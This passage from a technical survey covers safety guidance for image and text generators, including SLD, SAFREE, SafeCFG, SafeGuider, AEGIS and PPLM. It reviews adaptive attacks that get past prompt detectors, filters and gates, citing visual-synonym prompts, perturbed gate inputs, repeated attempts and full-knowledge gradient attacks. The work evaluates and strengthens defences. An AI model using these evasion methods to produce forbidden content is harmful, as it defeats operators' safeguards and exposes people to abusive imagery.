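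Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, turned negative guidance into a safeguard, the SLD of the previous section's tables. At each step the network makes three predictions, for the user's prompt $c$, for the unsafe text $S$ and for no prompt, and SLD combines them:

$$\tilde s=s(\varnothing)+w\Big(s(c)-s(\varnothing)-\mu\,\big(s(S)-s(\varnothing)\big)\Big)$$

The factor $\mu$ distinguishes SLD from an ordinary negative prompt. SLD compares the predictions for $c$ and $S$ element by element and sets $\mu$ to zero wherever a threshold test indicates that the prompt isn't leading towards the unsafe text. Most settings also apply no safety guidance in the first few steps, to preserve the composition, and carry part of each step's guidance over to later steps. The strongest setting, SLD-Max, applies guidance from the first step and has such a high threshold that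 it often behaves like an ordinary negative prompt.

The default unsafe text is a list of 20 keywords, including "hate", "nudity", "theft" and "cruelty". Schramowski and colleagues tested it by generating ten images for each of the 4,703 prompts in their own I2P collection, and counted an image as inappropriate if NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. The rate fell from 39% without guidance to 29% at the weakest setting and 9% at the strongest, SLD-Max. A plain negative prompt reduced it to 18%. The detectors' false-positive rate is also about 9%, so many of the images still flagged under SLD-Max may be harmless.

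Only 1.5% of these prompts contain toxic language, so SLD evidently responds to more than the prompt's wording. But average results overstate its protection against someone who wants a forbidden image, because that person would try many prompts and keep the worst one. In a random batch of 25 prompts, the worst could be expected to give inappropriate images 96% of the time without SLD and still 60% of the time with SLD-Max.

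SLD can recognise only what the operator's text names and what the generator associates with those words. An explicit classifier is also limited to the content its developers trained it on, but it doesn't depend on the generator's associations. SLD also needs a model that accepts negative prompts. *CGCE* points out that FLUX doesn't accept them, and neither do image models that work without denoising, such as Infinity.

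### Removing unwanted directions from the prompt

SAFREE, from Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, mainly changes the prompt's encoding. It encodes a list of unwanted phrases and treats all combinations of the resulting vectors as an unwanted subspace, a flat region within the space of encodings. Then it looks for the tokens that pull the prompt towards that region:

1. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the encodings of the others and measures the distance from this average to the unwanted subspace.
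2. If leaving out a token makes the distance more than 1% larger than the average for the other tokens, SAFREE marks that token as a trigger.
3. It replaces each trigger token's encoding with a projection that removes the part lying in the unwanted subspace, while keeping the result within the range of the original prompt.

The sampler uses the cleaned encoding for a number of steps that depends on how much the projection changed the prompt. With the published constants, the formula always gives between 5 and 9 steps. Another component weakens some coarse features of the unfinished image.

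Yoon and colleagues report these attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in per cent:

| Prompts | Unguided | SLD-Max | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1 | 57.0 | 11.4 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7 | 47.9 | 28.2 |
| P4D | 98.7 | 74.2 | 38.4 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7 | 83.7 | 58.5 |

SAFREE beats SLD on every collection, but more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still succeed against it. SAFREE did much worse on Ring-A-Bell in the tests by Na and colleagues and in *CGCE*.

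The trigger test is relative, which is a weakness. If every token contributes equally to the unwanted meaning, leaving out any one of them changes the distance by the same amount, so none stands out and SAFREE changes nothing. *CGCE* argues that something close to this happens with the T5 text encoder. T5 mixes the meaning of each word into its neighbours, so in a prompt for a picture of a naked woman, the encoding of "woman" also carries the nudity. When SAFREE cleans only the flagged word, the picture hardly changes. Forcing SAFREE to clean every token added only partial clothing.

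CGCE's trained detector recognised over 99% of nudity prompts from T5's output, so the information is still in the encoding. Projection fails because an unwanted concept does not occupy a flat region that it can remove. A trained classifier can learn a more complicated boundary, so its gradient need not fail in the same way.

### When kinds of harm pull in different directions

*When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that listing more kinds of content to block can weaken protection. This is a problem because operators usually want to block several kinds at once, and the obvious way is to list them all.

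They computed a separate safety direction for each kind of harm at each denoising step by taking the difference between two of the model's noise predictions, one of them for that harm's keywords. They then used principal component analysis to plot the directions in three dimensions. Some of the directions pointed opposite ways, and their relations changed from step to step. The plots are suggestive at best, because principal component analysis usually subtracts the average first, which can make directions look opposed even if the originals mostly agree.

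They also computed a retention ratio between the combined direction $g$ and each category's own direction $g_k$. As the supplement to *When Safety Collides* defines it, the ratio reduces to the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\frac{g\cdot g_k}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_k\rVert}$$

A ratio of 1 means the combined push is exactly in the direction required for this category, and a negative ratio means the push works against that direction. The ratio for the sexual category was notably low on sexual prompts.

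A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let $a=(1,0)$ be the direction away from nudity and $b=(-0.6,\,0.8)$ the direction away from hateful imagery. Their average is $(0.2,\,0.4)$, so the push away from nudity drops from 1 to 0.2. If the sampler used $b$ alone on a sexual prompt, it would move the picture 0.6 towards nudity. If $b$ were $(-1,0)$, the two directions would cancel. SLD puts all the keywords into one text and the network makes a single prediction for it, rather than averaging vectors, but a mixed prediction can be diluted in a similar way.

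The direct evidence comes from tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. NudeNet classified the images from the sexual prompts, and Q16 classified those from the violent prompts. The figures are percentages of images classified as harmful.

| Content steered away from | Sexual prompts, SLD | Violent prompts, SLD | Sexual prompts, SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 | 67.2 |
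| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 | 32.6 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 | 68.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 | 72.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 | 67.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 | 41.0 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | 63.0 |

The clearest result is that a longer keyword list dilutes the guidance. Against sexual prompts, SLD left 3.2% of images harmful with only the matching keywords and 48.8% with the full list. The gap was smaller for Stable Diffusion 3, at 7.8% against 18.2%. This also supports the suspicion that SLD scored poorly in *CGCE* because its keyword list was broad, since it scored much better when Na and colleagues gave it only sexual phrases.

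The evidence that the wrong keywords make outputs more harmful is weaker. Steering away from hate raised the rate of harmful outputs on sexual prompts by 5.2 points. With 500 prompts, that increase could be chance, and it nearly vanished with a more detailed keyword list. On violent prompts, every choice of keywords helped, and steering away from both hate and sexual content worked better than steering away from either alone. So the conflict depends on which harms the operator combines and how the keywords are worded. With the detailed list, steering away from all the categories still gave harmful outputs on 25.8% of sexual prompts, about half the rate with the default list.

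Xiang and colleagues' remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), steers away from one category at a time. At each step it compares the direction of the user's prompt with the direction of each category and gives SLD only the keywords of the closest match. For SAFREE, it picks the category whose subspace contains most of the prompt's encoding. These are the percentages of harmful images:

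| Prompts | SLD-Max | SLD-Max with CASG | SAFREE | SAFREE with CASG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 12.7 | 10.2 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| T2VSafetyBench | 25.2 | 9.8 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 15.7 | 9.8 | 24.2 | 17.5 |
| CoProv2 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 11.8 |

Image quality on everyday captions barely changed. Choosing the category again at every step seems to help, because a version in which GPT-4o chose it once from the prompt did worse on all three collections tested. But the largest gain partly reflects an unlucky list of keywords in SLD. When Xiang and colleagues replaced those keywords with synonyms, without using CASG, SLD's rate on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25.2% to 14.8%, about two thirds of CASG's improvement.

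The prompts in these collections come from users and language models, and the paper reports no attack computed against CASG. CASG pushes against only one category per step, so when a prompt combines two harms, CASG does not push against the other harm until it switches categories.

Would explicit classifiers conflict in the same way? Suppose an operator has one classifier per harm, with safe probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and multiplies them to get an overall probability of safety. The gradient of the logarithm is then

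$$(1-q_1)\,\nabla z_1+(1-q_2)\,\nabla z_2$$

Each harm is weighted by how strongly its classifier detects it. With the vectors above as $\nabla z_1$ and $\nabla z_2$, guidance pushes a picture that is probably sexual ($q_1=0.1$) and almost certainly not hateful ($q_2=0.99$) by $0.9a+0.01b=(0.894,\,0.008)$, almost entirely away from nudity. Ordinary classifier guidance therefore does automatically what CASG adds to SLD. The two pushes can still conflict when a picture shows both harms or one classifier detects a harm that isn't there.

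CGCE loses some of this protection when it removes several concepts, because it normalises the gradients from several classifiers before summing them. Normalising discards each gradient's size, which would otherwise indicate how much that concept needs correcting. If two classifiers contribute $a$ and $b$ at equal length, the sum is $(0.4,\,0.8)$ and most of the push away from nudity is gone. This is an inference from the update rule, not a measured effect. CGCE also scores the new encoding after each update and can correct it again, which should limit the damage.

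### Negative prompts on models with erased concepts

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that combining negative guidance with concept erasure often adds little and sometimes does harm. The reason to combine them is that one might catch what the other misses.

The formula for the implicit classifier suggests why. Negative guidance pushes along $s(S)-s(\varnothing)$, the difference that the unwanted words make to the prediction. Erasure trains the model to stop responding to those words, which shrinks the difference and weakens the guidance. If the model ignored the words completely, SLD would have no effect. Yet an erased model can often still produce the content from other encodings, which adversarial prompts can reach but the operator's keywords do not.

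Shin and colleagues therefore replaced the keywords with an encoding that still evokes the unwanted content in the erased model, and steered away from that. They found the encoding with concept inversion, the white-box technique that Na and colleagues used as an attack. This takes about 15 minutes per model and requires a set of harmful images.

The table gives defence success rates for four versions of DUO, from strong to weak erasure, on 95 Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts and 150 violent I2P prompts. The rates rely on NudeNet to detect nudity and Q16 to detect violence.

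| Erasure | DUO alone | SLD, keywords | SLD, recovered | SAFREE, keywords | SAFREE, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, strongest | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Nudity, strong | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Nudity, weak | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Nudity, weakest | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Violence, strongest | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Violence, strong | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
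| Violence, weak | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Violence, weakest | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

For nudity, SLD with keywords raises the rate by at most five points, and SAFREE lowers it in two of the four versions. The paper's title overstates the result for violence, where SLD raises the rate from 0.19 to 0.58 on the most weakly erased model. That exception fits the explanation, since a weakly erased model should still respond to the keywords.

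The recovered encodings give higher defence success rates in every row, but they also change the pictures more. For nudity on the most weakly erased model, SLD's prior preservation fell from 0.78 with keywords to 0.71 with the recovered encoding. Stronger erasure without guidance gives almost the same result, with a defence success rate of 0.93 and a prior preservation of 0.70. For violence, adding guidance did better than erasure alone. SAFREE with a recovered encoding reached a defence success rate of 0.95 at a prior preservation of 0.68, while the best version of DUO alone reached 0.75 at 0.63.

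An encoding recovered from one version of DUO also worked on the other three, with defence success rates against nudity between 0.91 and 1.00. It also produced a harmful image on the original model, so the erased versions still share part of that model's representation of nudity.

Schramowski and colleagues reported that SLD worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. The filtering didn't apply to the text encoder, and the model could still produce some nudity, so it probably still responded to SLD's keywords. The researchers advised against removing all such material from training data because SLD relies on what the model has learned from it.

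An explicit classifier has its own weights, so it can still recognise a concept that has been erased from the generator. This fits Na and colleagues' finding that STG helped DUO more than other training-free methods did. However, STG passes its gradient through the generator, so erasure could still weaken the steering even if the classifier detects the content correctly.

### Letting the prompt decide the direction

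SafeCFG, by Pan and colleagues, replaces the fixed unsafe text with a small trained network $A$ that reads the encoding of the user's prompt. The sampler uses the network's output where classifier-free guidance would use the empty prompt:

$$\tilde s=s(c)+\eta\,\big(s(c)-s(A(c))\big)$$

For harmless prompts, training pushes $s(A(c))$ towards $s(\varnothing)$, which gives ordinary classifier-free guidance. For harmful prompts the target is $2s(c)-s(\varnothing)$. Substituting this reverses the sign of the bracket:

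$$\tilde s=s(c)-\eta\,\big(s(c)-s(\varnothing)\big)$$

The sampler then moves away from the user's prompt. At $\eta=1$ the formula reduces to $s(\varnothing)$, as if the user had written nothing, and a larger scale pushes the picture away from everything the prompt describes, including the harmless parts. A network that only approximates this target may preserve more of the harmless parts. SafeCFG does not require the operator to combine a list of harms, so it avoids the dilution that Xiang and colleagues found in SLD.

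On I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising the scale of ordinary classifier-free guidance from 0 to 7.5 increased the share of images with nudity from 11% to 61%, because the model followed the prompts more closely. With SafeCFG, the same increase in scale reduced the share from 11% to 4%. With SLD-Max, the share was 6%, but the FID on everyday captions was 21.0, compared with 14.6 for SafeCFG and 14.2 without a safeguard. With either safeguard, 14% of the images from violent prompts were still flagged.

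Pan and colleagues report no tests with adversarial prompts. They also used I2P prompts for both training and testing without describing a split, so the safety figures may be too favourable even for ordinary use. SafeCFG relies on a trained prompt detector for its selectivity, much as CGCE does. If the detector classifies an adversarial prompt as harmless, the sampler applies ordinary classifier-free guidance, and a higher guidance scale strengthens the forbidden content.

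## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

Unlike a fixed list of prompts, an adaptive attack is a search for prompts that defeat the particular defence under test. Such a prompt has to do two things at once: the generator must still produce the forbidden content, and the defence must not react to it. For a defence that leaves some prompts alone and corrects or blocks the rest, the success rate is roughly a product:

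$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{passes the defence})\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{passes the defence})$$

A detector that is easy to evade can still protect well if the prompts that get past it no longer produce anything unsafe. An adaptive test measures the attacker's trade-off between evading the detector and producing unsafe output.

How strongly the two aims conflict should depend on what the defence examines. A detector that works from the prompt's encoding uses the same numbers as the generator, so removing everything it recognises as nudity may also remove what leads the generator to draw it. But the generator may respond to features of the encoding that the detector has not learned, and the attacker can keep those. Against a guide that scores the image, the attacker can succeed only with nudity that the guide fails to recognise.

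### Four defences and their developers' tests

Four papers on image generators include adaptive tests, which the developers of each defence ran themselves. None of these defences uses a classifier's gradient to steer generation.

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network as a classifier to score the encoding of the prompt's end marker, which summarises the whole text. Prompts that score above 0.5 for safety go straight to the generator. For the others, a search drops words until the encoding scores as safe, while keeping it close in meaning to the original. The search ranks candidates by the classifier's score but does not use its gradient.

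In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) put a learned vector $v^*$ in front of the prompt's encoding to push generation towards safe content. A classifier, which they call the gate, estimates the prompt's toxicity as a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the generator receives $\gamma v^*$. The classifier therefore controls the strength of the push but not its direction.

The oldest of the four, *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is a filter. It measures how far the signals inside the text encoder point in directions typical of unsafe prompts, and blocks the prompt if the total is too high.

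Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, steer inside the generator, at about a tenth of its attention heads, components that carry information from the prompt into the picture. Each selected head produces a vector $v$. AEGIS compares it with the vector $a$ that the same head produces for a fixed unsafe text, and pushes it away:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v-\alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v\rVert\,\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert},\qquad \omega=\min\Big(1,\max\Big(0,\frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\Big)\Big)$$

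The published value of $\beta$ is 0.01, so $\omega$ reaches full strength at a cosine of only 0.01 and works almost like a switch. The direction comes from a text, as in negative guidance.

The table gives the conditions and results of the adaptive tests. The comparison column shows the rate without the adaptive attack, except for AEIOU, where it shows the attack's success on a model without the filter.

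| Defence | Attacker's access | Stated budget | Judge | Comparison | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider | Full knowledge of model and defence | None | NudeNet | 0.46% | At most 1.84% |
| PromptSafe, training | The defence's training process | 20 optimisation steps | Image-safety classifier | 6.25% | 9.13% |
| PromptSafe, gate | The encoding that the gate receives | None | Image-safety classifier | 6.25% | 11.00% |
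| AEIOU | Copy of the text encoder, knowledge of the filter | 100 target prompts, nearly 50 GB of memory | Three people, and a classifier | 75–79% | 28–31% |
| AEGIS | Full knowledge of model and defence | None | Image classifiers | – | Near zero |

### Passing the detector and still getting the picture

In SafeGuider's test, the attack's two aims, getting past the recogniser and producing nudity, were in conflict. When the attack tried only to get past the recogniser, 7.34% of the prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those produced nudity, for a success rate of about 1%. The best compromise between the two aims had a success rate of 1.84%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 218 prompts, in which case the attack raised the number of successes from one to four. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 4.7%.

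However, the attack may have been weak. Qi and colleagues built it on MMA-Diffusion and had trained their recogniser on prompts from it. They also started from P4D prompts, nearly all of which the recogniser already caught. By contrast, 5.48% of sexual prompts from I2P passed without any adaptation. These might not all produce nudity, but they would have been a better starting point for an attacker.

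The success rate also leaves out part of the risk, because it counts an attack as failed once the recogniser catches the prompt, even though SafeGuider then rewrites the prompt and generates an image. On P4D, the rewriting removed 82.57% of the nudity that NudeNet had detected, so some rewritten prompts presumably still produced unsafe images.

Huang and colleagues ran SafeGuider as a baseline for AEGIS and judged the finished images. For nudity, 22% of the Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeded, compared with the 0.01% that Qi and colleagues report for prompts getting past the recogniser. The success rate was 37% for "visual synonym" prompts, which use harmless words for things that look like the forbidden content. A language model wrote these prompts, and nobody had fitted them to SafeGuider. Such a prompt can get past the recogniser and still produce an unsafe picture, because its encoding resembles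 that of a harmless prompt.

The 37% is probably too high as a measure of nudity. Huang and colleagues counted bare armpits, feet and bellies as violations, and these made up 130 of the 252 detections in unprotected images from the same prompts. Even a much lower rate would be far above 1.84%. Jing and colleagues also used SafeGuider as a baseline and, using a different classifier, judged 11.44% of its images unsafe on ordinary sexual prompts from I2P.

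AEIOU did worse than SafeGuider against an adaptive attack from the same MMA-Diffusion family, but the test was better. The attack started afresh from 100 prompts with plainly unsafe meaning, and three people judged each image by majority vote. They counted 28 successes, close to the 31 found with the classifier, so the result doesn't depend much on the judge. The successful prompts lost some of their intended meaning in getting past the filter. Their average similarity to the target, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.885, compared with 0.932 on the model without the filter.

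Wang and colleagues then added 25 successful attack prompts to the filter's training data, with extra weight, and the success rate fell to between 6% and 7%. This helps an operator who finds such prompts, but one round of retraining doesn't show what happens when the attacker adapts to the retrained filter. Combining the original filter with ESD, a method that changes the generator's weights to erase a concept, reduced the successes to zero. The attack was designed around the filter and the text encoder but not the changed weights, so only one of the two defences was tested against an attacker who knew about it.

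The attacker's memory requirement rose from under 10 GB to nearly 50 GB, because the attack had to work through all the attention heads that the filter measures. Wang and colleagues count this as a further obstacle, but it is a modest one. The 80 GB card they used in their own experiments would be enough, and an attacker can rent one like it.

### Attacks on a defence's internal values

Both of PromptSafe's tests give the attacker powers that a person typing prompts doesn't have. The attack that raised unsafe output to 9.13% disturbed the training of $v^*$, which would require access to the developer's training run. The result shows how much sabotaging the training weakens the defence, but it is little evidence of how well the defence resists hostile prompts.

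The attack on the gate is more relevant, because a prompt might produce a similar error. It altered the encoding that reaches the gate, which cut the gate's accuracy on malicious prompts from 99% to 70% and its average toxicity estimate for them from 0.99 to 0.59. The push towards safety therefore kept more than half its strength on average. This may be why unsafe output rose only to 11.00%, compared with an average of 38% for the unprotected model in the paper's main comparison. If an attack brought the estimate close to zero, $\gamma v^*$ would nearly vanish and the generator would run practically undefended. The attack was designed only to mislead the gate, not to find prompts or encodings that also give unsafe pictures, so it doesn't show whether these two aims conflict.

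The choice of judge makes the result somewhat less certain, because Jing and colleagues used a checker from the same source to select the safe examples for PromptSafe's training. If both miss some kind of unsafe picture, the training may have let it through, and the test would not count it.

Huang and colleagues attacked AEGIS by adjusting part of the prompt's encoding. The push is triggered when the selected heads align with the unsafe direction, so they tried to prevent that alignment while keeping the encoding close to the original. The attack suppressed the trigger, but the encoding moved far from the original and the share of unsafe images stayed near zero. They conclude that the generator needs these heads to produce unsafe content.

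That may be right, but the attack aimed to get close to the original encoding, which is a poor substitute for aiming to produce an unsafe picture. Many other encodings might produce the forbidden content without triggering the defence, and the attack's objective did not reward finding them. A near-zero success rate can also mean that the pictures were ruined. When Huang and colleagues steered randomly chosen heads as a control, at most 1% of attacks seeking nudity succeeded, but FID rose to 260, compared with 69 for AEGIS. An adaptive test should therefore report the quality of the attacked images along with the success rate.

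Attackers may not need to adapt to AEGIS on some models. On FLUX.1, 48% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 40% of the visual synonym prompts still produced nudity by the paper's broad measure.

### The missing test of gradient-based guides

We know of no published test in which the attacker differentiates through a gradient-based safety guide, although one may exist. This limits every conclusion about the robustness of classifier guidance. CGCE and STG perform well on published attack prompts, but there is no measured success rate for an attacker who optimizes prompts to defeat their corrections.

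The four tests above are at best indirect evidence about gradient-based steering. SafeGuider's recogniser resembles CGCE's detector, since both score the prompt's encoding and do nothing when the score falls on the safe side of 0.5. But STG checks the image repeatedly, so an attacker would have to find an unsafe image that its classifier passes at most checks, or one that its corrections fail to change. This could be much harder than fooling a prompt detector, or easier if the classifier misses many kinds of unsafe image. None of the four defences works this way, so we can't tell which from their results.

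### What a convincing test would need

The attack should take gradients through the whole sampler, including the guide's corrections. In text-embedding steering, each correction is itself a gradient: the sampler replaces the encoding $c$ with $c'=c+\rho\,\nabla_c g$. For a fixed noisy image, a small change in $c$ then changes the corrected encoding by

$$\frac{\partial c'}{\partial c}=I+\rho\,\nabla_c^2 g$$

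The second term describes how the guidance changes as the prompt changes. An attacker who leaves it out assumes the guidance is fixed and will misjudge how the defence responds.

This takes a lot of memory, which may help explain why no such test has appeared. Na and colleagues found that steering needed about 37 GB of extra memory for a batch of four images, or about 9 GB per image, to pass gradients through a single denoising step. Storing the same amount for 50 steps would take over 450 GB per image, before counting the second derivatives. Recomputing intermediate values when they are needed would save most of the memory but make the run longer. An academic group could probably do this for a few hundred prompts.

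Gradient attacks can also fail even when a successful prompt is nearby. The gradient gives an attacker little useful direction where CGCE's classifier is overconfident, or where a threshold in CGCE or STG switches the steering on or off. A test should therefore include attacks that need no gradients, such as automated searches that only submit prompts and inspect the images, and attempts by skilled people.

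Comparing the two kinds of attack also checks the test itself. An attacker with full knowledge can do everything a less informed one can, so the full-knowledge success rate should be at least as high. The results for AEIOU pass this check, since an attack that could only query the defended model never succeeded, while the attack with knowledge of the filter succeeded on 28% to 31% of targets. The results for SafeGuider appear to fail it, because prompts written without any knowledge of the defence succeeded more often in Huang and colleagues' test than the full-knowledge attack did in Qi and colleagues'. The two papers count successes differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a better adaptive attack exists.

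Researchers should plot the attack's success against the attacker's budget, measured in queries, optimisation steps and computing time. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final figure is not an upper limit. None of the four papers reports such a curve. Qi et al. and Huang et al. vary the balance between evasion and the attack's other aim, but not the effort spent.

Using the same classifier as guide and judge distorts the results of an adaptive test more than those of a test on a fixed list of prompts. A successful attack on a gradient-based guide produces an unsafe image that the classifier scores as safe. If the same classifier judges the results, the measured attack success rate would be near zero even when the attacker has completely defeated the defence. The best remedy is to have people judge at least a sample of the images that the guide passed.

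Finally, someone other than the defence's developers should run the attack. Developers know their system best, but they have little reason to keep improving an attack once it has failed. Rival researchers have a reason to make the defence fail, and they usually run other people's defences with default settings, as Huang and colleagues did with SafeGuider. An evaluator with no defence of their own to promote would be more credible than either.

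### Many attempts

Even a reliable success rate per attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p=0.04$ and $n=50$, this is $1-0.96^{50}$, or 87%. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
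|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% | over 99.9% |

An operator who wants to keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts below 5% needs a success rate of about 0.1% per attempt. None of the adaptive tests is large enough to establish a rate that low. Even if every attempt failed, a test would need about 3,000 independent attempts to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

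Real attempts aren't independent, so assuming independence can overstate or understate the chance of success, depending on what the attacker does. Suppose the attacker submits the same prompt repeatedly with different random noise. Some prompts may work nearly every time and others never. In the extreme case, 4% of prompts always succeed and the rest always fail, so 50 repetitions of one randomly chosen prompt still have a 4% chance of succeeding at least once. If half of all prompts never succeed and the other half succeed 8% of the time, the average per attempt is again 4%, but 50 repetitions of one randomly chosen prompt have a 49% chance. Trying 50 separately chosen prompts brings the chance back to 87% in both cases.

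An attacker who learns from each result can do better than the formula predicts. The attacker can use a picture that is nearly right to decide which prompt to change, and many people can use a working prompt once somebody publishes it. The operator can lower the chance of success again by limiting queries, suspending accounts after repeated detections, or retraining on prompts that got through, as Wang and colleagues did. The calculation also assumes that every attempt takes the same resources. An attempt in the AEIOU test required a full optimisation run on a large processor, while an attempt with a visual synonym prompt needs only a sentence from a language model.

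## Tests on text generators

Text consists of tokens from a fixed list with nothing in between, so a guide's gradient can't change it in small steps, as it can when it makes a pixel in an image slightly brighter. The gradient has to act on something continuous inside the model, either the hidden states or the probabilities of the possible tokens. Most language models also generate text from left to right without revising it, so a guide has to score the opening of an answer before the rest exists, whereas an image sampler can still correct the whole picture late in the process.

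### Steering GPT-2 through its hidden states

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) applied classifier guidance to OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Their method, PPLM, is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what gradient steering of text involves.

GPT-2 stores arrays called keys and values for every earlier token and uses them to compute the next one. PPLM leaves the earlier words alone and changes this store, $H$. Before each new token it starts from a change $\Delta H$ of zero and repeats the update

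$$\Delta H\leftarrow\Delta H+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $a$ is the property the developer wants, such as non-toxic text, and $p(a\mid\cdot)$ is the guide. The step size $\alpha$ acts as the guidance scale. At $\gamma=1$ the update keeps only the gradient's direction, as in CGCE. PPLM makes 3 to 10 of these updates per token and then samples the token from the altered model. Each update needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, while the unsteered model needs one forward pass per token.

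The guide has to score a token before the model generates it, so PPLM gives it the average of all the tokens' encodings, weighted by their probabilities. According to the paper, this estimate is biased. This resembles scoring the predicted clean sample in image guidance, because the guide receives a blend that may not match any real continuation.

Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked steering would soon produce unrealistic text that merely fools the guide, much like an adversarial gradient in an image. PPLM has two safeguards against this. Each update includes a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the unsteered model. The sampler then blends the steered probabilities $\tilde p$ with the unsteered ones $p$:

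$$p_{\text{final}}\propto\tilde p^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\,p^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

The exponent $\gamma_{gm}$ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95, so the blending is quite weak. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and steering has raised the probability of one from 0.01% to 50%. Blending with an exponent of 0.95 lowers it only to 39%.

Too much steering produced an obvious failure. With a guide that rewarded any word from a list of scientific terms, steering at ten times the usual strength turned a passage about potatoes into the word "experiment" repeated. A less visible failure is also possible. PPLM's trained classifiers read the language model's internal arrays, which the gradient changes, so a classifier's score could rise while the chosen words stay much the same.

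Human ratings suggest that this was not the main effect. In one test, annotators found the requested sentiment in 19.3% of unsteered texts and 39.6% of steered ones. Generating ten unsteered texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest did about as well, at 41.5%, and combining the two methods reached 73.7%. The gradient therefore changed the sentiment readers perceived, although steering alone reduced the average fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

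### The 2019 detoxification test

Dathathri and colleagues also used a one-layer toxicity classifier, trained on labelled online comments, to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text. They tested it on ten adversarial triggers, which are strings computed to make GPT-2 produce racist text, and four volunteers labelled the results. Steering reduced the number of toxic texts from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 of 500 (4.6%), though the most effective trigger still produced toxic text 6 times out of 50.

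Across three prompts that only named an ethnic or religious group, the number of toxic texts fell from 15 to 10 out of 150. The change was not statistically significant for any of the three prompts, and for one the number rose from 4 to 5.

Steering cut the odds of toxic text by a factor of about 36 for the triggers and 1.6 for the ordinary prompts. Ideal guidance would cut both by the same factor if the guide separated toxic from harmless text equally well in both cases. The guide may have recognised the toxic text that follows a trigger more easily. The triggers may also have been fragile, since an attack computed for the exact unsteered network could fail after almost any disturbance of its hidden states. Random changes to the hidden states, of the same size as PPLM's, would have been a useful control.

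The triggers came from code that other researchers had released for attacking ordinary GPT-2. Because the attack was transferred to PPLM and not designed against it, the test is only weak evidence about how PPLM holds up under adaptive attacks.

### Weighting each possible token

Gradients are hard to use with a fixed vocabulary, but they are also less necessary because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A safeguard can score these candidates and change their probabilities directly.

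Let $V_t$ be the probability that the complete answer will be safe if the model adds the token $y_t$ and then continues as usual. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of safe answers has next-token probabilities

$$p(y_t\mid\text{text so far},\text{safe})=p(y_t\mid\text{text so far})\,\frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}$$

This is the text counterpart of exact guidance at a scale of 1. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent reward-weighted decoding methods, which instead multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V_t}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The paper's own method removes every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and rescales the remaining probabilities. Neither approach needs a gradient during generation.

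Suppose that, given a hostile prompt, the model begins a harmful answer with probability 99% and a refusal with probability 1%. The correct values are 0.98 for the refusal and 0.02 for the harmful opening. The table gives the chance of a refusal under each of the three rules, first with these values and then with a guide that wrongly gives the harmful opening a value of 0.55.

| Rule | Correct values | Harmful opening scored 0.55 |
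|---|---|---|
| Multiply by $V_t$ | 33% | 2% |
| Multiply by $e^{5V_t}$ | 55% | 8% |
| Remove tokens below 0.5 | 100% | 1% |

Removing tokens protects best when the classifier is right, but it gives no protection once an error pushes the harmful opening's score over the threshold.

If the values were exact, value filtering would never complete an unsafe answer, provided that at least one token passed the threshold at every step. $V_t$ must be 0 or 1 when the answer is complete, so a final token that makes the answer unsafe has a value of 0 and the filter removes it. In practice, a trained classifier estimates the values, so safety depends on how accurate its estimates are.

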